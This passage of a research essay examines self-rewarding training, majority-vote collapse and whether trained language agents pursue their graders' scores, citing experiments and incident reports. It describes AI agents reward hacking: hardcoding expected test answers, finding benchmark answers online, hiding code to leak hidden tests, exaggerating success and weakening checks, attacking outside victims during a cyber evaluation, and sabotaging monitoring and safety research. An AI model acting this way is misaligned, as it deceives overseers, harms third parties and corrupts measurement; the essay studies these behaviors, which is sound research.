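| Keep every rewrite, whatever its score | No inflation | Inflation | Inflation |
| Have the same judge score the final draft again | The score falls back | The score stays high | The score stays high |
| Keep every rewrite and secretly reward mentions of the sea | No more sea than before | No more sea than before | The sea appears more and more often |

The third test is the most informative for the dispute about Turner's argument. If the author starts writing about the sea when told only to improve the essay, it is adapting to the judge's errors. If it doesn't, the inflation probably comes from habits that both copies share. The experiment would also need a reliable outside score. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) sets two conditions for such a score: the researchers must not have used the test tasks to select changes, and the outside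 grader must not share the judge's systematic errors. Of 90 studies of systems described as recursively self-improving, only 60 percent reported results on tasks that met the first condition.

So far, the essay experiment gives little support to the idea that the model searches for ways to fool itself. The model acting as author writes one draft per round, and nothing in the loop compares drafts by their scores. But the judge's comments show which changes would earn a better score, and the author model makes them. This supports Byrnes's point that a system can drift towards its evaluator's errors without any part of it wanting to. The drift in these experiments was mild, and produced overwritten essays rather than anything like the symbols on the blackboard.

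An agent that plans in a long chain of thought may be more exposed to this problem than the essay writers were, because it proposes and evaluates its ideas in the same context. An easy precaution, modeled on the offline judge, is to have a fresh copy of the model evaluate the finished plan without seeing the reasoning that led to it. This wouldn't catch a mistake that every copy makes, such as mistaking silicon carbide for diamond.

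## What happens when a language model is trained on its own judgments?

Self-refinement does not change the model's weights, so a mistake in its judgment affects only the text it is working on. In *self-rewarding training*, the model's own judgments or confidence supply the reward, and each round changes the weights. If the model mistakenly rates a bad output highly, training can make it produce more outputs like that one. Because the same network writes and judges, training also changes how it judges.

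### A model that grades its own answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tried this with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. They first trained it on 3,200 answers written by people and on 1,630 examples of scoring, which they kept only if the scores agreed with human rankings. Then the loop began:

1. A separate model, which never changes, writes new requests.
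2. The model in training writes four answers to each request.
3. It scores each answer out of 5 for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It does this three times and averages the scores.
4. The highest-scored and lowest-scored answers form a pair. If their scores are equal, the program discards the pair.
5. Training makes the better-scored answer more likely relative to the other one.
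6. The updated model goes through the same steps, both as writer and as judge.

The table shows the results. GPT-4 decided which answers won, and the judge's accuracy is how often it ordered two answers as people had.

| Model | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Judge's accuracy | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-rewarding | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| After one round | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
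| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

Both the answers and the judge improved, but the judge gained more from people's scoring examples than from self-training. The examples raised its accuracy from 65.1 percent by over 13 points, and the two rounds of self-rewarding added another 3.

The answers also more than doubled in length. Language models tend to give longer answers higher scores, so length may explain some of the wins, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. When they compared answers to 50 requests themselves, without knowing which model had written each answer, they also found that later models had a larger advantage over the starting model. The models hardly improved at mathematics and logic, and their accuracy on one set of school mathematics problems fell from 60.3 to 57.7 percent over the two rounds.

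### Training the judge as well

If the writer improves and the judge doesn't, the writer may start to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) therefore adds a third role, the *meta-judge*, played by the same model. The model writes seven answers to each request and judges each answer eleven times. The meta-judge then picks the better judgment from each pair of judgments on the answer whose scores vary most. Training then makes the model more likely to judge the way the meta-judge preferred.

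The method also controls the length of answers. Suppose the best answer to a request scores 5 and the worst scores 3. In the last round, the program chose the shortest answer scoring at least 4.2 as the winner and the longest answer scoring at most 3.8 as the loser. Average length then stayed close to 2,000 characters.

The experiment started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model that already followed instructions well. The table shows its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, which was 25.5 percent before the first round.

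| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding with length control | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Meta-rewarding | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |

It is less clear that the judge improved. When each model picked its best and worst answers, GPT-4 agreed with the meta-rewarded model's choices 64.5 percent of the time by the last round, and with the self-rewarding model's 64.4 percent of the time. On pairs that GPT-4 had ranked beforehand, agreement was 57.4 percent for the meta-rewarded model and 53.0 percent for the self-rewarding model, but the original Llama model had already reached 56.0 percent.

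The judge also began to give higher scores. Its average score for a fixed set of answers by the original model rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 in two rounds. The meta-judge chose the judgment with the higher score in 63 percent of comparisons in the first round and 98 percent in the second, and training on these choices taught the judge to score higher. The scores crowded together near 5, which made good answers harder to tell apart. An equal rise in every score would have been harmless, because training uses only the order of the answers. The experiment trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* names the meta-judge's biases as an obstacle to going further.

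### Rewarding agreement

A model can also reward itself without writing any judgments. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. Training then shifts probability towards answers that were already likely. In a simple version, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100 percent. Three answers with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent would move to about 66, 24 and 11 percent after one round. This helps if the most likely answer is usually right, but the reward contains no information about whether it is.

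Majority voting works in a similar way. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each problem 64 times. They treated the most common final answer as correct and gave matching answers a reward of 1 and the rest 0. The model trained on the test problems themselves but never saw the correct answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialized in mathematics, improved from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on AIME 2024, a difficult competition, and from 46.7 to 83.4 percent on MATH-500, a set of 500 varied problems. Its accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell slightly, from 29.1 to 27.7 percent.

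On MATH-500, training on votes worked nearly as well as training on the correct answers. The gains were larger on easier problems. A smaller model improved by 45 percentage points on the easiest fifth of the difficulty scale and 17 on the hardest. Its answers to the easiest problems also shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. The limit was 3,072 tokens, so part of the gain may come from more answers finishing within the limit.

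### How a popular mistake takes over

Suppose a model gives a popular wrong answer to a problem 40 percent of the time, the right answer 30 percent of the time, and scattered other answers the rest of the time. Enough answers are sampled for the popular one to win the vote, and each round of training doubles the odds of the rewarded answer. All these numbers are invented.

| Rounds of training | Popular wrong answer | Right answer | Other answers |
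|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 57% | 21% | 21% |
| 2 | 73% | 14% | 14% |
| 3 | 84% | 8% | 8% |
| 5 | 96% | 2% | 2% |

The average reward equals the share of answers that match the vote, so it rises from 0.40 to 0.96 while accuracy falls to 2 percent. Anyone who watched only the reward would think training was going well. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which the "false-popular" answer gains votes in each round, and proposes checking answers with an outside tool.

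The same process would have raised accuracy from 40 to 96 percent if the popular answer had been right. Suppose the popular answer is right for 70 percent of the problems, and the other 30 percent are like the one in the table. Average accuracy then rises from 37 to about 67 percent, even though the model becomes much less accurate on those 30 percent and confident in its wrong answers.

Chance also affects which answer wins. In a vote of only 64 answers, the right answer in the table would win the first round about one time in six, and training would then push the model towards it. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that researchers have documented failures of this kind of training but lack a formal account of when the votes are reliable.

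Zuo and colleagues explain why voting can work even when the majority is often wrong. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the most common answer was right for only 37 percent of problems, yet 92 percent of the individual rewards were correct. They call this a "lucky hit". Suppose that 17 of 100 answers agree on a wrong number, 5 are right and the other 78 are wrong in various ways. Those 78 differ from the most common answer, so they correctly get a reward of 0, and 78 percent of the rewards are correct.

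This explains less than it seems to, because all 17 rewarded answers are wrong and the 5 right ones get nothing. Training on that problem still moves the model towards its most common wrong answer. The benefit has to come from elsewhere, such as better reasoning habits that carry over between problems. There is evidence of such transfer from one run, where the model's average accuracy ended more than 20 points above its majority-vote accuracy at the start. That couldn't happen if each problem developed separately, as in the table. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also reports that training on incorrect majority votes can still improve reasoning.

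Researchers have proposed making the vote more cautious. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only if agreement on it is strong, and also trains the model away from answers that are probably wrong. According to *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simple vote throws away information about less common answers, some of which may be right. Neither approach helps much with a mistake the model makes nearly every time, because agreement on it will be strong.

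### Rewarding confidence

Intuitor, a method from Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, rewards a model for being certain of each token as it writes. If the vocabulary has V tokens and the model gives token j the probability pⱼ of coming next, its certainty at that point is

−(1/V) Σ log(V pⱼ), summed over all tokens j.

The reward is the average certainty over the whole answer. With a vocabulary of two tokens, certainty is 0 when the model gives each a 50 percent chance, about 0.5 at 90 and 10 percent, and about 1.6 at 99 and 1 percent.

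The table compares this reward with two others for Qwen2.5-3B, a small general-purpose model. All three methods used the same 7,500 mathematics problems. The last two columns show results on coding tests, which were not part of the training.

| Reward | School mathematics | MATH-500 | Writing code | Predicting a program's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
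| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Confidence | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Training on confidence worked almost as well as training on correct answers in mathematics, and better on code. But results from a smaller model show that such gains can occur without new knowledge. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.2 percent on the school problems and often repeated itself. Training on confidence raised its score to 71.1 percent, close to the 74.7 percent it reached with correct answers. A model can't learn school mathematics from its own confidence, so most of the ability must have been present before training, and the model learned to write coherent solutions.

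### Early gains, then decline

*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three confidence rewards, including Intuitor's, on the same 7,500 problems. Most of the models improved for about 20 training steps and then got worse, sometimes ending below where they had started. A breakdown of Qwen2.5-3B's answers to MATH-500 shows why.

| Training steps | Right, in the required format | Right, in the wrong format | All right answers |
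|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

(The paper gives the last total as 235, but its figures add up to 261.) In the first 20 steps, the model solved no more problems than before, and by step 40 it solved fewer. It seemed to improve in those first 20 steps because the usual way of scoring counts only answers in the required format.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to overconfidence. They show mathematically that, under simplifying assumptions, all three rewards make the model's choice of the next token more predictable. Words such as "but" and "wait", which often begin a second thought, tend to appear where the model is uncertain. In one model, their frequency fell by more than a third over 80 training steps. At first, the greater predictability stops the model from rambling, but later the model settles on its first idea even when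 that idea is wrong. The exception to the decline was a model with extensive training in mathematics, which kept improving. Models that already followed instructions well gained little, which fits the view that better formatting was the main benefit.

The most severe collapse came from majority voting. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at about double its starting level. On two of the sets, voting did about as well as training on correct answers. On the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the reward jumped towards its maximum. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every problem with a few meaningless tokens and the final answer 1.

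Always answering 1 is the best possible strategy under this reward because the model never disagrees with itself, as it sometimes would if it honestly attempted hard problems. The strategy also works on problems the model hasn't seen, so a large and varied training set encourages it. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on just the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model settled on one answer to each problem. The rewards then no longer differed, so they provided no further training signal, and accuracy stayed high. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* likewise finds that small datasets prevent collapse.

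Three precautions helped on the harder set:

- Stopping at the peak, which the researchers could locate with correct answers to 1 percent of the problems.
- Taking the votes from the original model and keeping them fixed. Training was then stable, and accuracy was about as high as with votes that changed during training.
- Using only the easiest third of the problems. The model showed no collapse in three passes through them, even when the researchers picked the problems by how strongly the model agreed with itself.

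Fixed votes help because the model can't change them by changing its answers. If the original model voted for 12 on one problem and 7 on another, answering 1 to both earns no reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) likewise separates the reward from the model's current state, and also reports more stable training.

### What the successes relied on

Mathematical proofs are a promising case for self-judgment, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on what the model thinks of it. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) presents a model that writes and checks proofs. DeepSeek trained a *verifier* to find errors in proofs and added a check on the verifier, because it sometimes reported errors that weren't there. DeepSeek rewarded the proof writer for finding and fixing problems in its own work before it submitted a final version. When proofs became too hard for a single check, DeepSeek used more computation to check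 them and trained the verifier on the resulting labels, without human annotators.

The model performed strongly on competition mathematics, so training on self-judgment doesn't have to end in collapse. The check on the verifier has the same purpose as the meta-judge, but it tests whether a reported error is really in the proof. That question has a definite answer, unlike the meta-judge's question of whether a chat answer deserved a 4 or a 5. Labeling harder proofs without people also depends on a verifier that already detects errors well. If the verifier consistently missed one kind of error, repeating the check would produce the same wrong label each time.

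The other successes also used information from outside the loop.

| Method | Source of the reward | Outside information |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | The model's scores | Human answers and rankings, and another model, Claude 2, to choose when to stop |
| Meta-rewarding | The model's scores, and its verdicts on them | Human rankings, and a rule against long answers |
| Majority vote | Agreement among answers | Problems with one short answer, which a program can compare |
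| Confidence | Certainty about each token | Mathematics problems chosen by people |
| Vote with early stopping | Agreement among answers | Correct answers to 1 percent of the problems |

All of them also started from a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing. That writing was probably the most important source of outside information in the experiments with votes and confidence, because those rewards can only favor some of the answers a model already gives. The amount of new outside information can be small. A few correct answers, even too few to train on, are enough to show when the reward has stopped tracking accuracy.

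### Pressure without a motive

The model that answered 1 to everything exploited its reward completely, but this doesn't show that it wanted a high reward or knew there was a vote. Each update made the rewarded answers more likely, and the updates continued after agreement had stopped being a sign of correctness. These updates led the model to the loophole, as in the case of the actor that paints diamonds blue.

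The collapsed model therefore isn't an example of Turner's grader-optimizer. Unlike evaluation-child, it could produce its answer as a fixed habit, without predicting any reward.

But the collapse does support Shah's claim that a grader used only in training also needs to be hard to fool. Turner's side can reply that a majority vote is an unusually bad grader, since it changes along with the model and depends on nothing else. The fixed votes support this reply, because training on them was stable even though they contained many errors. A grader used in training may therefore not have to be perfect if the model can't influence it.

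A reflective agent couldn't protect itself here by choosing its thoughts carefully, because a model in training doesn't choose its updates. Even if it foresaw that the next thousand steps would make it answer 1 to everything, it couldn't prevent this without some control over its own training, or developers who act on its warning.

It is harder to say what a model comes to value under such training. Suppose voting has made a model better at mathematics without causing it to collapse. The model may now care about correct answers, it may have learned habits that usually produce them, or it may aim to give whatever answer most of its copies would give. All three would look the same on problems where the most common answer is right, and measuring accuracy and agreement can't distinguish them.

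Researchers could test this by giving the model a problem whose answer is easy to check and telling it that most of its copies chose a particular wrong answer. A model that aims for correctness should check and keep the right answer, while one that aims for agreement should switch to the copies' answer, especially if it is told that only agreement counts. Habits might produce either response, so the researchers would have to vary the situation, for example by claiming that the copies had agreed on a different wrong answer. If the model kept changing its answer to match the reported vote, in situations unlike its training, that would be evidence that it aims for agreement and isn't just following a habit.

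## Do today's trained agents pursue their graders' scores?

Turner's critique of grader-optimization relies on the claim that developers can use a grader to train an agent without producing one that mainly wants the grader's approval. He had argued for this earlier in 2022, when there was little evidence from capable agents. Language models that write code and use tools now cheat on some of their tests, occasionally in very ingenious ways, and researchers have begun to ask whether these models want high scores or something else.

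### What a reward does

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) is about reinforcement learning, in which a reward makes the decisions that led to it more likely in similar situations. Turner called an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without the reward. He didn't expect training to produce such an agent by default.

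Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. At that moment, the robot's network is probably processing trash, cans and arm movements, so the reward strengthens the rules that connect them. Turner asks why the robot would seize the button after later learning that it delivers the reward. Pressing it would strengthen the habit of pressing it, and a robot that wants trash put away can predict that this habit would leave more trash on the floor.

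An agent could become a reward optimizer if it was already thinking about reward when the reward came. Someone who eats pizza while thinking how rewarding it will be becomes slightly more likely to act for the sake of reward. But Turner argued that a reward doesn't create such thoughts by itself. A robot trained to put trash away in a blue room could in principle learn to do it so that the walls will be blue, but nobody expects that.

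Turner disputed the objection that training must select agents that want reward because it selects agents that get a lot of it. He replied that this reasoning fails for evolution, since few people mainly aim to have descendants. He added that selecting for reward also selects for everything that goes with it. If an agent gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favors reaching red objects just as strongly as wanting reward.

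This reply is convincing for a single task but weaker for many different tasks. Mazes and sonnets may both have a grader, even though they have no red object in common. Turner acknowledged that training on many tasks might repeatedly strengthen thoughts about reward, although it would also strengthen the ability to do each task. He hadn't yet analyzed what happens when training starts from a language model, and in 2023 he limited the essay to methods that adjust an agent's choices directly, without a learned world model. In December 2025, he conceded that language models make reward-seeking more plausible than he had thought. Their training text covers reward and graders, so they already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen.

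### Agents that cheat on their tests

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects recent cases for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares also works. In one case from 2025, METR, an organization that tests AI systems, tried several ways of asking for honest work on a programming task.

| Addition to the request | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
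| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

The percentages are all multiples of 5, which suggests a small number of attempts, so the differences between the requests may be due to chance. But none of the requests came close to stopping the cheating, which could mean that the agents didn't recognize it as cheating. However, Rogero adds that some models mention an instruction not to cheat in their written reasoning and then cheat anyway.

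The cases from 2026 are more elaborate. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which published test it was taking and searched for the answers online. It succeeded in two runs and failed in sixteen. When developers at Qwen blocked some of the commands their agents were using on the code-sharing site GitHub, the agents tried others.

Cheating has also made models' abilities harder to measure. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended mostly on how METR (2026) scored the model's cheating.

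| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of them robust. Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task, its intermediate submissions concealed code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR cautions that the wording of prompts and task instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

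In the most serious case, in July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation attacked several victims, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests. Rogero describes this as an apparent attempt to cheat on the evaluation. Training may have made such an attack more likely. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models had been exploiting one of the company's internal systems for over two months. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and continued the training, which had already been rewarding models that searched for exploits.

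### Three explanations

Suppose an agent has to repair a program that fails one of its tests. It adds a line that checks for the failing test's input and returns the expected answer, leaving the fault in place. It may do this because it wants a high score and the tests determine the score. It may be acting out of habit, because similar shortcuts earned rewards in training. Or it may want to succeed at the task and believe that the task is to make the tests pass.

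Models can develop habits without any interest in the score. In one of Rogero's examples, OpenAI used a reward model to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality, and this reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The trained models mentioned them more often, OpenAI used some of their answers to train further models, and several versions kept bringing up goblins. We can explain this without supposing that any of them knew which answers the reward model scored highly.

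The three explanations predict different outcomes when the grader changes. The table describes pure cases, but a real agent may be a mixture of them.

| Change | Agent that wants the score | Agent with learned habits | Agent that wants to succeed at the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent believes nobody will score its work | Has no reason to cheat, and perhaps none to work | Cheats as before in familiar situations | Still does whatever it thinks the task requires |
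| The grader starts to reward something else | Follows the grader, even at the task's expense | Changes little until it has more training | Changes only if its idea of the task changes |
| The developers announce that the tests are flawed | Exploits the flaws if they still raise the score | Changes little | Works around the flaws or reports them |

The cheating itself is weak evidence for any one explanation. An agent that finds a new way to cheat when the old one is blocked has more than a narrow habit, but it could be pursuing either the score or what it regards as success. Rogero cites a study by Kunvar Thaman in which 72 percent of reward-hacking episodes contained an explicit written rationale. Thaman took this to mean that models often present an exploit as legitimate problem-solving, which fits the explanation that they are pursuing task success. But the earlier experiments with hints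 showed that a model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of why it acts.

The word "reward" adds to the confusion. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) discusses a definition under which a model reward hacks only if its undesired behavior earns high reward from the function used to train it. Sol's cheating on METR's tests wouldn't automatically qualify, because METR's scores weren't used to train Sol. If Sol was pursuing METR's score, it had learned to care about graders in general.

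In December 2025, Turner replied to people who thought this cheating had refuted him. He distinguished finding an unintended solution, such as writing the expected answers into a program, from trying to raise the reward signal for its own sake. He argued that almost all the cheating researchers had seen was of the first kind. He also noted that when an Anthropic experiment gradually encouraged a model to tamper with its own reward function, the model almost never did so. This is a fair defense of the 2022 essay, but it doesn't explain why the models look for unintended solutions.

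### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The best evidence on whether today's trained agents pursue their graders' scores comes from an experiment in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research. The paper defines reward-seeking as how much a model's beliefs about what its grader prefers affect what it does. Foster defines a grader-optimizer in nearly the same way, as an agent whose choices depend on what it thinks the grader would output.

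The obvious way to run such a test is to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model may recognize this as a test. In one transcript, a model said that it should side with users because that was what graders would reward. In another, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code that users were said to prefer. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs by training them on invented documents. To measure the effect on coding style, they did the following:

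1. They chose two interchangeable ways of writing something in the programming language Python, such as building a list with a loop or with a one-line expression.
2. They trained one copy of a model on about 9,200 articles, memos and other texts. Half of these said that the grader rewards the one-line version, and half said that users prefer the loop.
3. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
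4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each used the one-line version.

The documents described only what the grader and the users liked, not how AI models behave, so the copies had no behavior to imitate. The two preferences had to conflict. In a preliminary version with only one preference, models inferred that everyone else shared it, so a model that wrote what the grader liked might have been trying to please the users.

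To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. By Foster's definition, the first model is a grader-optimizer, at least on these tasks. The researchers trained it on purpose, in much the same way as the model that pleases users, although Turner estimated that a grader-optimizer would be "very very hard" to train.

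They then tested saved versions, or *checkpoints*, of OpenAI's o3 from a training run for capabilities that included no safety training. In one test, the model has promised a supervisor that it will be honest, and it can finish a coding task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often the model broke it.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership prefers honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers finishing the task |
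|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

When the model believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, the odds of breaking the promise were about 68 times as high for the later checkpoint and about twice as high for the earlier one. Simple habits would have produced similar rates in both columns. A model that only wanted to finish the task would have broken the promise in both cases, but the later checkpoint gave up the task 91 percent of the time when it believed that the grader preferred honesty. So on this test, wanting the grader's approval explains the results best.

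The other results were similar. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence on the model's style tended to grow during training relative to the influence of users, leadership or a fictional European law. When the documents set two of these other authorities against each other, the effect changed little during training. Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the ordinary model and 86 in a version that had learned to reward hack.

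The earlier checkpoint broke its promise less often after reading either set of documents than after reading none, probably because both sets drew attention to honesty. Comparing the two columns should remove most of this effect, but the researchers can't rule out subtler differences between the documents. They also can't tell from this method whether a model pursues approval for its own sake or for some further purpose, such as avoiding changes to its values. Released models may also behave differently, because these checkpoints had no safety training.

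A habit of finding out what the grader rewards and doing it is hard to distinguish from an aim when it adapts to new information about the grader and overrides both the task and the developers' wishes. Even if the behavior is only a habit, it would lead to the same trouble.

In December 2025, Turner predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning would not produce a reward optimizer. To prove him wrong, a system would have to choose reward over the task more than 70 percent of the time in varied situations, and also try to influence the reward signal, for example by tampering with it or deceiving whoever assigns it. The promise experiment doesn't meet this standard, because it covers one kind of situation and the model pleased the grader instead of interfering with it. But evaluation-child never tampers with his model of his mother either. The critique of grader-optimization mainly concerns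 whether an agent's choices follow the grader, and in this experiment they largely did.

### Correct answers that teach cheating

Turner's 2022 essay also makes a positive claim, that a reward strengthens the thinking behind an action and not only the action. Azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tested something close to this (TurnTrout is Turner's username). They used programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating the wrong one as a special case. The experiment had three steps:

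1. A language model solved the problems under a prompt that encouraged it to cheat.
2. The researchers sampled ten solutions to each problem and kept only honest ones. A second language model checked for cheating, and Azarbal then read many of the solutions and removed two or three that it had missed. This left 146.
3. They trained models on these honest solutions, along with the reasoning that led to them, but removed the encouragement to cheat from the prompt.

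GPT-4o cheated more often after this training, even though none of the solutions it was trained on involved cheating. GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, which had cheated a lot beforehand, cheated less. But every model cheated more than a copy trained on the same solutions with the original prompt left in.

The reasoning in the training samples probably explains much of this. Half of the samples mentioned a test, 32 percent included a plan to pass the tests, and 20 percent included a remark that one test was wrong. Turner concluded that training had strengthened the models' tendency to consider cheating, and that they then cheated more when they had the chance. This supports his view of how training works. It also supports Shah's example of the AI that makes diamonds while thinking about pretty, transparent rocks, because judging the results correctly didn't keep the models from learning the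 wrong lesson.

Readers raised good objections in the discussion of *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. One suggested training on the answers without the reasoning, and expected most of the effect to disappear. Another pointed out that repeating a line of reasoning doesn't necessarily repeat the computation that produced it, since a network may learn to write the same words in a different way. The models also learned by imitation, without rewards, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

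Developers can use the effect in the other direction. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2026) proposes generating answers under a prompt that discourages misbehavior, then training on them as if they had been written under a prompt that permitted misbehavior. This kept models from learning to flatter users, write special cases for wrong tests, or overwrite the functions that evaluate their code. The training signal was as flawed as before, so the protection came from the change of prompt.

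### How far the lesson spreads

Learning to cheat can also affect behavior unrelated to tests. According to Rogero's summary, Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) found that models became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research after they learned to reward hack. Further training on human feedback removed this behavior from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

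None of the three explanations straightforwardly predicts sabotage. An agent that wants a high score would sabotage safety research only if that helped its score, and a habit of exploiting tests need not lead to sabotage. Anthropic tested a remedy called *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model can still earn rewards by cheating, but it then picks up less of the other misbehavior. So the effect of a reward seems to depend on whether the model was breaking the rules when it earned it. Nobody fully understands why the remedy works, and other researchers have found gaps in its protection.

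How far cheating spreads to new exploits also varies between models. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, training models on some types and testing them on others. GPT-OSS models readily extended their cheating to new exploits, while Qwen 3 models did so only when the researchers explicitly asked them to cheat. The same training may therefore give one model a fairly general aim and another a few narrow habits, so a single explanation may not fit every agent.

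### Taking the grader away

Researchers have tested what happens when a model's beliefs about its grader change, but convincing a model that it has no grader is harder. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. A model like this may suspect a hidden grader even if developers repeatedly deny that there is one.

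Ordinary use is an imperfect substitute for such a test. The research group Transluce searched real coding sessions for cases where agents exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Rogero reports that Transluce found high rates of both, with flagrant or highly consequential cases in nearly 2 percent of sessions. The behavior therefore persists when no training reward is at stake, as the explanation about habits predicts. But users also judge the work, so an agent that wants approval also has a reason to tell them it succeeded.

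If models do pursue approval, the danger will become harder to measure. An agent that follows its grader should behave well in any safety test it recognizes, and training it not to misbehave may only teach it what the test rewards. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's cheating was so visible, because this showed that OpenAI could detect and report such behavior. METR says it could become more worried if a later model cheats much less, since that model may have learned not to get caught.
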